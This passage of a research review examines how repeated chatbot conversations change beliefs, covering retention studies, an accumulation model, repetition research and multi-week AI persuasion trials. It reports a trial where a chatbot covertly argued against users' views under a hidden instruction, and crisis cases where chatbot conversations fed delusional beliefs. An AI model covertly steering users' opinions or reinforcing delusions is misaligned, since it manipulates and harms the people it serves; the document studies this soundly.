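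A quiz taker who knows the answer to a trivia question can check a persuader's claim without help. Someone discussing a new theory of mathematics with a chatbot usually can't, so the decline in persuasion during the quizzes may not carry over to the crisis cases. The quizzes also changed topic every few minutes, and Claude's chats averaged about two turns and 70 words per question. The decline therefore reflects how trust in a persuader changed over ten unrelated topics, and provides little evidence about whether a tenth argument on one topic works less well than the first.

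### Why conversation length must be random

In the existing experiments, participants mostly chose when to stop, so a correlation between conversation length and attitude change is weak evidence that length matters. The correlation can differ greatly from the actual effect of length.

Suppose that everything after the first reply has no effect. Half the participants are open-minded. They move 15 points after the first reply, enjoy the discussion and stay for nine turns. The other half move 3 points and leave after three turns. A graph of attitude change against length would then have a slope of

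(15 − 3) ÷ (9 − 3) = 2 points per turn,

even though the extra turns did nothing. The bias can also run the other way. Someone who is convinced after two turns has little reason to go on, while a stubborn opponent may argue until the software ends the conversation. Longer conversations would then appear less persuasive even if every turn helped. Researchers can adjust for things they measured beforehand, such as interest in politics, but not for a change of mood in the third minute.

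In Liu and colleagues' data, quiz takers who received more words from the persuader agreed with it more often, by about one point per 90 words. The association shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also accounted for features such as emphatic words like "completely". Quiz takers who keep asking questions also receive more words, so even the original association could partly reflect quiz takers' willingness to listen.

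A better experiment would have the software randomly choose the number of turns before each conversation and end the conversation after that many. The researchers would compare participants by assigned length, including those who quit early. Each group would need a control group that had a neutral chat of the same length, since an hour at a keyboard may itself affect how people answer. To reduce the problem that Moore and colleagues describe, most participants would state their opinion only before and after the conversation.

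An experiment should also vary the number of claims independently of the number of turns. Four turns with three claims each and twelve turns with one claim each both deliver 12 claims. Four turns with nine claims each and twelve turns with three each both deliver 36. If only the total amount of information matters, the short and long conversations in each pair should persuade equally well. If the back-and-forth also matters, the twelve-turn conversation should persuade more in both pairs.

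None of the existing experiments randomly assigned some people to a short conversation and others to a long one with the same persuader, though some randomised parts of this design. Argyle and colleagues compared one message with six turns, and Costello and colleagues compared one message with a full dialogue. Costello and colleagues also varied the length of replies, as did Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026. Moore and colleagues had some conversations of exactly four turns and others of two to ten, but the four-turn conversations were mostly about general debating topics, while the others were about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job.

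Even a complete version of this experiment would reveal little about crisis cases unless its conversations were far longer. Most of the 19 chat-log users had at least one thread of more than 550 messages. Exchanging 550 messages would take almost six hours at the pace of the 2025 experiments, and few volunteers would do that in one sitting.

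## How much of one conversation's effect lasts

The effects of conversations on different days can add up only if some of the earlier effect remains when the next conversation starts. To measure how much remains, researchers ask participants the same questions again weeks or months later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still present. If participants differ from the control group by 10 points right after a conversation and by 4 points a month later, retention is 40 percent.

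### Political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a month after one of their 2025 experiments. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36 percent of the effect remained for conversations on ten issues taken from opinion polls, and 42 percent remained for conversations on a much wider range of issues. Both figures cover only the people who answered the follow-up.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back in September 2026. About 69 percent of the people who had discussed political issues (2,782 of 4,055) rated their attitudes again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

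The AI therefore kept about 14 percent of its effect and the humans about 5 percent. These shares are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 percent of its original effect. The humans' true retention could also be as high as 26 percent, so the results don't show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly than persuasion by humans. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not published a plan for it in advance.

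Hackenburg and colleagues argue that careless answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that lasted reflect a real change of mind, but it doesn't apply to the other 11 points, some of which may never have reflected one.

The effect on behaviour seems to have faded too. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation.

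In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. More than a month later, about 34 percent of the change in candidate preference remained. About 16 percent of participants did not return for the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to their original preference, 25 percent of the change would have remained.

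The researchers got these estimates by checking how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up. Some people may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments, so this method isolates the chatbot's effect less well than comparing the randomly assigned groups. The group comparison suggests that 26 percent of the immediate effect remained, but that remaining effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues defend their method with simulations in which it detected a lasting effect 85 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the group comparison.

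Their results for voting intentions show how noisy the direct comparison is. Immediately after the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot had raised intended votes for Harris by 3.06 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot had raised intended votes for Trump by 2.22 points. At the follow-up, the differences were 2.97 and 0.04 points. This contrast is more likely due to chance than to a real difference in how long the two effects lasted.

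### Conspiracy theories, misconceptions and moral judgements

Other experiments found little or no fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Ten days and two months later, average belief was within a point of its level at the end of the conversation. Even if the 14 percent of participants who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would be 12.7 points, or about 76 percent of the immediate effect.

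*Science* later attached an expression of concern to this paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The authors report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which they updated in September 2026, lists corrected samples of 748 and 1,346 people and still describes a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own. The errors are therefore a weak reason to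 doubt the main finding.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a similar result for misconceptions. Two months after discussing a misconception with an AI, people believed it about 20 points less than a control group that had discussed a neutral topic with an AI. People who had read a textbook passage instead believed it about 12 points less than the control group. The AI dialogue had a reliable advantage over the textbook at ten days but not at two months, so its added benefit may have partly faded.

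In a small study of moral judgement, the effect was larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. For another four, the conversations were neutral. Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. For acts the chatbot had tried to excuse, their average rating was 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up.

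The further drop of 0.17 points was not statistically significant. A combined index of changes in the chatbot's intended direction exceeded the control index by 0.107 immediately and by 0.128 two weeks later, an apparent retention of about 120 percent. With so few participants, these figures are also compatible with an effect that stayed the same or shrank somewhat. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out another explanation, that participants moved in the chatbot's direction because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. A smaller change in how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared by the follow-up.

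Larger studies can also give imprecise estimates of retention. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a dialogue meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. With 400 participants, it found that 102 percent of the effect remained after 14 days, but the interval around the change between the two measurements includes a loss of almost half the effect.

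| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | 102% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | About 120% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 34% (25% if dropouts kept nothing) |
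| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% (76% if dropouts kept nothing) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British political issues | Median of 10 months | 14% |

### Why retention differs

How long the effect lasts probably depends a great deal on the subject of the conversation. In both the voter and conspiracy experiments, participants explained their views in writing, then had three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with a chatbot that responded to those views with factual arguments. Yet voters kept about a third of the change after a month, while conspiracy believers kept nearly all of it after two months. Someone choosing between presidential candidates hears new arguments from both sides every day, whereas someone who has given up a theory about a faked moon landing may not think about it again until the researchers follow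 up.

If so, some of what looks like forgetting is the result of other people's persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose, but later corrections reversed the increase. An effect might therefore last longer in someone who no longer talks to anyone who would disagree. None of these follow-up studies tested this possibility, which would matter for the crisis cases.

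Factual content is another possible explanation, since *Just the Facts* found that conspiracy dialogues lost most of their effect when the chatbot had to avoid facts and reasoning. But facts can't be sufficient for a lasting effect, because the AI in the 2026 Hackenburg experiments made about 37 factual claims per conversation and most of its effect still disappeared within ten months. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, even provides evidence against the factual explanation. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 argued about free trade and legal kidney markets by appealing to consequences, moral duties or emotions, or by telling stories. Only the stories still had an effect after seven weeks, although some change remained after eighteen weeks when all the strategies were combined. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more,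 but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

The studies' follow-up times also differ too much for a simple ranking. The conspiracy study stopped at two months, so nobody knows whether its effect would have lasted ten months.

### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose every exposure adds b points and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Immediately after the second exposure, the total is b from the new conversation plus br left over from the first. After n exposures it is

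b + br + br² + … + brⁿ⁻¹ = b(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches a ceiling of b ÷ (1 − r). At the ceiling, people lose as much between conversations as they gain from each one.

As an illustration, let b be 10 points and let 40 percent of the effect survive each month, roughly as in the 2025 Hackenburg follow-up. With one conversation a month, the totals are 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points, and the ceiling is

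10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

A year of monthly conversations would thus achieve less than twice as much as one conversation.

With weekly conversations there is less time for the effect to fade. If it decays at a steady exponential rate, meaning that the same proportion disappears every day, the share surviving a week in a 30-day month is

0.4^(7/30) ≈ 0.81.

The total would be about 30 points after four weekly conversations, with a ceiling of about 52. The weekly user ends up changing about three times as much as the monthly user, even though each conversation is equally persuasive. These figures illustrate the formula and are not forecasts for real users, because the model depends on two doubtful assumptions.

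### Does the effect decay steadily?

If people kept 40 percent of the effect each month, the share remaining after ten months would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that about 14 percent of the effect remained, and even the lower end of their interval corresponds to about 3 percent. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different AI models and issues, so they aren't points on a single curve. Still, the gap is so large that steady decay is unlikely.

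A better guess is that part of the effect fades quickly and part stays. If 14 percent is permanent and 40 percent remains after a month, the other 86 percent must have shrunk to 26 percent of the original effect, which means about 30 percent of it survives each month. This necessarily matches both figures, because the calculation used them. A decline that gradually slows but never quite stops would fit them equally well.

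The difference becomes important over long periods. If 14 percent of each 10-point effect is permanent, every conversation leaves behind 1.4 points that never fade. Twelve monthly conversations would then produce a total of

(12 × 1.4) + 12.3 ≈ 29 points,

where 12.3 is the level at which the fading part settles. Steady decay gives 16.7. The total would also keep rising by 1.4 points a month, with no ceiling except the end of the scale. A small lasting effect that hardly matters after one conversation could therefore matter a lot after a hundred.

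### Equal additions and daily contact

The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount is also doubtful, because it soon leads to impossible results when conversations are daily. At 40 percent monthly retention, about 97 percent of the effect survives from one day to the next, so the formula gives a ceiling of more than 300 points. Someone who started at 50 on a 100-point scale would reach 100 on the sixth day.

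Each additional conversation must therefore eventually add less. One simple alternative is that every conversation moves a person a fifth of the remaining distance to 100. For someone starting at 50, the first conversation still adds 10 points, but a second one immediately afterwards would add only 8. The table compares the ceilings under the two assumptions, with steady decay in both.

| Frequency | Ceiling if every conversation adds 10 points | Ceiling if every conversation closes a fifth of the gap |
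|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 17 points | 15 points |
| Weekly | 52 points | 28 points |
| Daily | 332 points (impossible) | 45 points |

The choice of assumption matters more than anything else in the model for daily conversations, but hardly matters for monthly ones, because most of the effect fades before the next conversation. In practice, the effect each conversation adds could also shrink much faster than in this example, for instance if the chatbot repeats itself or the user becomes suspicious. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, though the subject rarely came up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effect.

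The daily figures also rely on a guess about how much of the effect fades during the first night, because none of these experiments followed up sooner than a week later. A large part of the effect might disappear within hours and the rest fade slowly, which would lower the totals for someone who chats once a day. It would make less difference to someone like Allan Brooks, who averaged 14 hours a day with ChatGPT for three weeks. He had little time to forget between exchanges, so how far his beliefs could move would have depended mainly on how much each further exchange added.

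## What research on repeated messages found before chatbots

A dose-response curve relates the amount of exposure to the size of the effect, showing how much each further exposure adds. Psychologists and advertising researchers were measuring such curves decades before chatbots existed. The experiments were easy to run because researchers could use a slide projector to show a sentence once to some people and nine times to others, chosen at random. The shape of the curve depends on whether the repeated message was a fact, a nonsense word, an argument or an advertisement, and on whether researchers asked people about truth, liking or agreement.

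### Repeated statements seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and had them rate their confidence in the truth of each one. All of them sounded plausible, but few students would have known which were correct. One was the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. The students saw some statements in every session and became more confident that these were true, whether they were or not. Their ratings of the other statements didn't change.

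Three exposures are too few to show the shape of the curve relating repetition to perceived truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested up to 27. Participants read trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting each was. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

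| Times shown in the first session | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new statement) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one showing produced half as much gain as 27 showings (0.62 points versus 1.23), and nine showings produced 93 percent as much. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant.

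Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, with equal gains per doubling and no ceiling. Their averages flatten somewhat faster than that. Adding one to the number of showings, as they did so that new statements could go on the scale, the gains from 1 to 9 showings and from 9 to 27 are

(4.78 − 4.26) ÷ log₂(10 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.22 points per doubling

(4.87 − 4.78) ÷ log₂(28 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.06 points per doubling.

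With 57 participants, the difference between 0.06 and 0.22 points per doubling may well be noise. It hardly matters at 27 repetitions, but it matters a great deal when extending the curve to a crisis case. If a single claim came up 1,600 times, roughly the number of delusional messages per user in the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, the repetitions would double almost six more times. The truth rating would then reach about 5.2 at the lower rate and about 6.2 at the higher one, which is above the scale's maximum of 6.

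### When repetition fails to convince

The usual explanation of illusory truth is processing fluency. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. The effect should therefore shrink when people have a better way to judge whether a statement is true, and it mostly does.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repeated statements seemed truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The effect was 0.47 when people simply read or heard the statements the first time, but 0.10 when they had to judge whether each one was true. If something during the first phase of the study marked a statement as false, such as an unreliable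 source or a later correction, repeated statements seemed less true than new ones by 0.18 standard deviations. A bare "false" label made no reliable difference to belief in either direction, though this finding is based on only five results.

The effect also persists after a delay. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed ratings from 567 people and found the effect in those made immediately and after a day, a week and a month.

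Repetition seems to increase belief much less when people find a claim absurd. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment with highly implausible statements, such as "A monsoon is caused by an earthquake". On average, participants rated repeated statements as slightly less false, but still clearly false. Repetition made 53 percent of participants more inclined to believe the statements, had no effect on 19 percent and made 28 percent more sceptical. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition has not reliably increased belief in extremely implausible statements. Repetition alone is therefore a poor explanation of how someone comes to believe they have supernatural powers. It might do more to increase belief in related claims that sound ordinary, such as that experts often dismiss new discoveries.

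### Liking rises and eventually falls

People also come to like things simply because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) opens with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The professor said the other students went from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship.

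For a more controlled test, Zajonc showed 72 people invented "Turkish" words on cards and had them pronounce each word after the experimenter. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess whether each one meant something good or bad. People guessed better meanings for words they had seen more often. He varied which words each person saw most often, so the result couldn't be explained by some words sounding more pleasant than others. In a second experiment, people only looked at made-up characters resembling Chinese ones, and the pattern was the same. The ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

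On this kind of curve, the effect of further exposure depends heavily on how much came before. Other researchers had found no exposure effect for ordinary English words, and Zajonc replied that none was to be expected. If someone has already met a word 1,000 times, ten more encounters add 1 percent, or about 0.014 doublings. Going from 0 to 10 encounters with an invented word is about 3.5 doublings on the scale that Hassan and Barber used. If persuasion works at all similarly, someone who has heard arguments about immigration for twenty years, like most subjects in persuasion experiments, is far along the flat part of the curve. Someone whose chatbot has just introduced a new theory, as in many crisis cases, would be at the steep beginning.

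Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures, probably too early to see liking decline. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking first rises with exposure and later falls. Hassan and Barber, discussing this meta-analysis, put the peak at about 62 exposures. They point out that their own experiments would have missed a peak in perceived truth at a similar number.

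### Repeated arguments help, then irritate

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the classic experiment on repeated arguments in 1979. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of their article, 193 students sat in a language laboratory and heard a recorded case for spending more on their university one, three or five times. Some heard that the plan would leave tuition fees alone, and others that it would cost them an extra $70 a quarter. They then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and had three minutes to write down everything they had thought while listening.

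Students agreed most with a message after hearing it three times. Their unfavourable thoughts became rarer with moderate repetition and more common again with heavy repetition, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. Students who remembered more of the arguments hadn't changed their minds more, so learning the content better doesn't explain the rise in agreement. Cacioppo and Petty argue that hearing a good argument once or twice more gives people time to see its point, but that further repetition makes them bored or feel pushed, so they start looking for objections.

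The explanation is plausible, but students may also have listed thoughts that justified the rating they had just given. The experiment tested just three doses, so it shows only that the peak lies somewhere between one and five hearings.

An experiment by Koch and Zerback, described by Hassan and Barber, shows how the two processes can occur together. Participants read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers notice that the founder wanted to persuade them, and they trusted him less. On this account, irritation depends on people recognising an attempt at persuasion. But repetition can also make people less critical. Claypool et al. discuss experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie in which people thought less analytically about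 persuasive messages they had encountered before.

### Advertising and the value of variety

Advertisers call the rising and falling halves of the inverted U wear-in and wear-out. In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, Schmidt and Eisend found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Memory for the advertisement rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. People's memory of an advertisement can therefore keep improving while their opinion of the product hardly improves.

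The figure of ten exposures is not settled. WARC, a marketing trade publication, reports that later researchers consider the usual target of three to ten exposures outdated, partly because people now see so much more media. These researchers measured intention to buy, which may peak at a different number of exposures than attitudes do. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) analysed 97 studies of verbal learning and concluded that the effect of repeated advertisements also depends on the time between them.

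Advertisers have long tried to postpone wear-out by changing the advertisement. Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, tested two ways of doing this with a fictional pen. In one experiment, with 294 students, they kept the arguments and changed the pictures, layout and wording. This helped only among students who had little reason to care about pens. In that group, students who saw the same advertisement four times liked the pen less than those who saw it once, but students who saw four different versions did not. At eight exposures, variety no longer helped.

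The other experiment, with 200 students, varied the arguments and kept the pictures the same. This time, variety helped the students who expected to choose a free pen afterwards. On a scale from −4 to +4, they rated the campaign 1.15 after three exposures if each advertisement had made new arguments, and −1.05 if all had made the same ones. After five exposures, varying the arguments gave no advantage.

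Each advertisement contained two arguments, so three varied ones gave students six arguments and three identical ones gave them two. The benefit at three exposures could therefore have come from the extra information or from relief from boredom. An effect of extra information would fit the 2026 Hackenburg experiments, in which chatbots that made more claims persuaded more. The result at five exposures is harder to explain this way, since ten arguments did no better than two. But each group had only about 20 students, too few to show that the benefit had disappeared completely.

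### A month of television

All these experiments were short, and most used material nobody had strong feelings about. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested exposure closer to months of conversation. They recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and paid a randomly chosen group to watch its more liberal rival CNN during September 2020. The American journalism magazine CJR (2022) reports that the roughly 800 participants said they watched 14 hours of Fox News a week, and that 92 percent of them identified as Republicans. The paid group had more than 300 people, who earned $15 an hour, took regular quizzes on what they had seen, and watched an average of nearly six hours of CNN a week.

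Six hours a week comes to about 25 hours over 30 days. That is seven or eight times the longest total conversation time in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, but less than a tenth of the time Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT.

*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the article that Broockman and Kalla published in 2025, reports that viewers learned from the rival channel and that their attitudes moderated rather than hardened. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the two researchers emphasise partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out others. If this is how the effect works, a month of CNN differs from hearing one argument a hundred times because every evening brings the viewer new information, and there is no reason to expect wear-out after three or ten evenings.

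Everyone in the paid group had the same offer and chose how much to watch, so the experiment doesn't provide a dose-response curve. It does show how much the effect of exposure depends on who chooses it. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media has power partly "because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". Viewers who needed $15 an hour to watch CNN had little reason to continue once the money stopped. Any change of mind would then have had to last through their usual Fox News viewing.

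In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomised when and how heavily a candidate for governor of Texas advertised on television in different parts of the state. Daily polls showed a strong effect on voting preferences that soon faded. Because the study used real campaign advertising and real voters, it is better evidence about politics than a laboratory study of pens. However, voters may hardly think about a 30-second advertisement, and opinions probably last better when people have worked them out at length.

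Repetition may slow the fading of attitude change. In an older laboratory experiment, people who heard a message five times kept more of their attitude change four weeks later than people who heard it once, especially if the source was highly credible. The accumulation formula in the previous section assumes that the same share of attitude change lasts no matter how often someone hears the message. If repetition raises that share, the formula understates the combined effect of many conversations.

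### How far the curves apply to chatbots

| Source | What people met repeatedly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan and Barber | Unfamiliar trivia, up to 27 times | Perceived truth rises early, then flattens |
| Montoya and colleagues | Material from 81 articles on mere exposure | Liking peaks, at about 62 exposures |
| Cacioppo and Petty | One recorded argument, up to 5 times | Agreement peaks at 3 hearings |
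| *Advertising Repetition* | Advertisements | Attitude peaks at about 10 exposures |
| Gerber and colleagues | Campaign advertising on television | Effect fades soon after exposure |

The peaks are too far apart for any one number of exposures to mark the general point where repetition stops working. An "exposure" also isn't a consistent unit. Zajonc's 25 exposures took 50 seconds in total, less time than many people need to read one long chatbot reply. It is also doubtful whether the conditions that produced these curves hold in a chatbot conversation, and not all the reasons for doubt suggest that a chatbot would have more influence.

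A chatbot seldom repeats itself word for word. Judging by the pen experiments, this should delay boredom. It also need not weaken the illusory truth effect, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetition and rewording that kept the meaning. But rewording one idea fifty times is cosmetic variety, which helped only people who didn't care much about the subject, and users in crisis cases care intensely. They may also notice patterns under the new wording, as the quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues possibly did when they came to trust the AI less.

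Students in the language laboratory who thought of an objection on the fifth hearing got no answer from the recording, but they could have typed it to a chatbot and received one. If unanswered objections cause the downturn, answering them might delay or prevent it. But Costello and colleagues found that one tailored message reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as a full dialogue, so answering objections as they arise may matter less than this suggests.

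Those students also couldn't leave, whereas someone who is tired of a chatbot can close the window. Wear-out would then show up as shorter or rarer conversations, with no decline in belief among the people who continue. Heavy users are by definition those who didn't tire of the chatbot or came back anyway, so their belief could keep rising with exposure even if the average volunteer's eventually falls. Users who start the conversation themselves and hear their own ideas confirmed also have less reason to suspect persuasion than the readers of the microcredit interview did.

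Opposing messages matter more for how long an effect lasts than for how it builds up. Nobody contradicted the trivia statements in Hassan and Barber's experiments, yet each additional repetition raised belief by less, so isolating a user from other opinions wouldn't necessarily make repetition more powerful. Campaign advertisements compete with the other side's advertisements, the news and conversations with relatives, so the rapid fading of their effects may be a poor guide to how long a belief lasts in someone who discusses it only with a chatbot.

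## Experiments with repeated persuasive AI conversations

Recorded speeches and advertisements provide only indirect evidence about the effects of repeated chatbot conversations. A direct test would have the same people talk with a persuasive chatbot repeatedly while researchers track their opinions. Two large trials published in 2026 come close. In one, 770 Italians discussed a single topic with a chatbot in weekly ten-turn conversations for four weeks. In the other, Americans spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of one policy.

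### Four weekly conversations in Talk2AI

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Italian trial, Talk2AI. Each participant talked with the same randomly assigned model every week: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a model from the French company Mistral. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their position. The model had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in their arguments, and on-screen cards gave participants ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

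After each conversation, participants used sliders to rate how strong their initial arguments still were, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how human the chatbot seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Participants' convictions stayed largely stable. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, and a typical rating moved by only about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Yet many participants said the conversations had changed their opinion considerably. Carrillo and colleagues interpret those answers as a sense of having been influenced, which can occur without a lasting change of belief.

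Participants also differed consistently from one another. In a statistical model of self-reported opinion change, the measured characteristics explained 17 percent of the variation, which rose to 55 percent when the model also included a separate baseline for each person. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor, and agreeable or extraverted people also reported more change. But people who trust chatbots may be more willing to credit them with influence, and some people give high ratings to everything. These data are therefore not enough to support the claim that chatbots persuade "only" susceptible people.

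A bigger problem is that the trial had no control group that skipped the conversations or chatted about something else. If growing tired of the subject lowered people's conviction about climate change by 5 points over the month, and the chatbot raised it by 5 points, the ratings would stay the same and the chatbot would appear to have no effect.

The ratings also miss any change during the ten turns of the first conversation, because participants gave the first rating afterward. If that conversation had a large effect and later ones added little, the ratings would look stable. Hassan and Barber found roughly this pattern for repeated trivia.

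The models also had no assigned side to argue; their hidden instructions covered fallacies, length and staying on topic, according to Carrillo and colleagues' description of the dataset. A model might have strengthened one person's conviction and weakened another's, and the two changes would cancel out in an average. Talk2AI is therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot with a persuasive goal could achieve in four weeks.

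### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a persuasive goal and had proper control groups. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used a purpose-built chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to do ordinary tasks on the platform, such as planning trips. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

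The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income
- 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot
- 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

Under the hidden instruction, if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was supposed to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case for persuasion, since few Americans have settled opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects.

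At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income, had a short conversation inside the survey, and answered the questions again. The 632 had the openly persuasive conversation, while everyone else discussed something unrelated, such as their impressions of autumn. The researchers measured the covert effect before this conversation and the open effect immediately after it.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval from just below zero to 0.069), while one conversation of open persuasion moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). When answers to the question about a basic income of $1,500 a month were recoded as a yes-or-no vote, the effects were about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

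There was no sign of a gradual build-up either. In seven weekly surveys, the estimated covert effect on a single question ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. But these surveys would probably have missed a build-up to an effect as small as 0.034. An effect growing steadily to that size would have been about 0.017 halfway through, and the standard error of each weekly estimate was at least that large.

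### How much persuasion the covert chatbot delivered

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, the policy had come up in at least one conversation for 60 percent of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

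A mention was also not always an argument for the intended side. The chatbot argued that side to only 44 percent of the covert group, in an average of 1.2 conversations per person across the whole group. Those who heard it at all therefore had about

1.2 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2.7 such conversations in eight weeks.

The arguments were short too. When the covert chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. For the average person in the covert group, that makes roughly

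1.2 conversations × 54 words ≈ 65 words in eight weeks.

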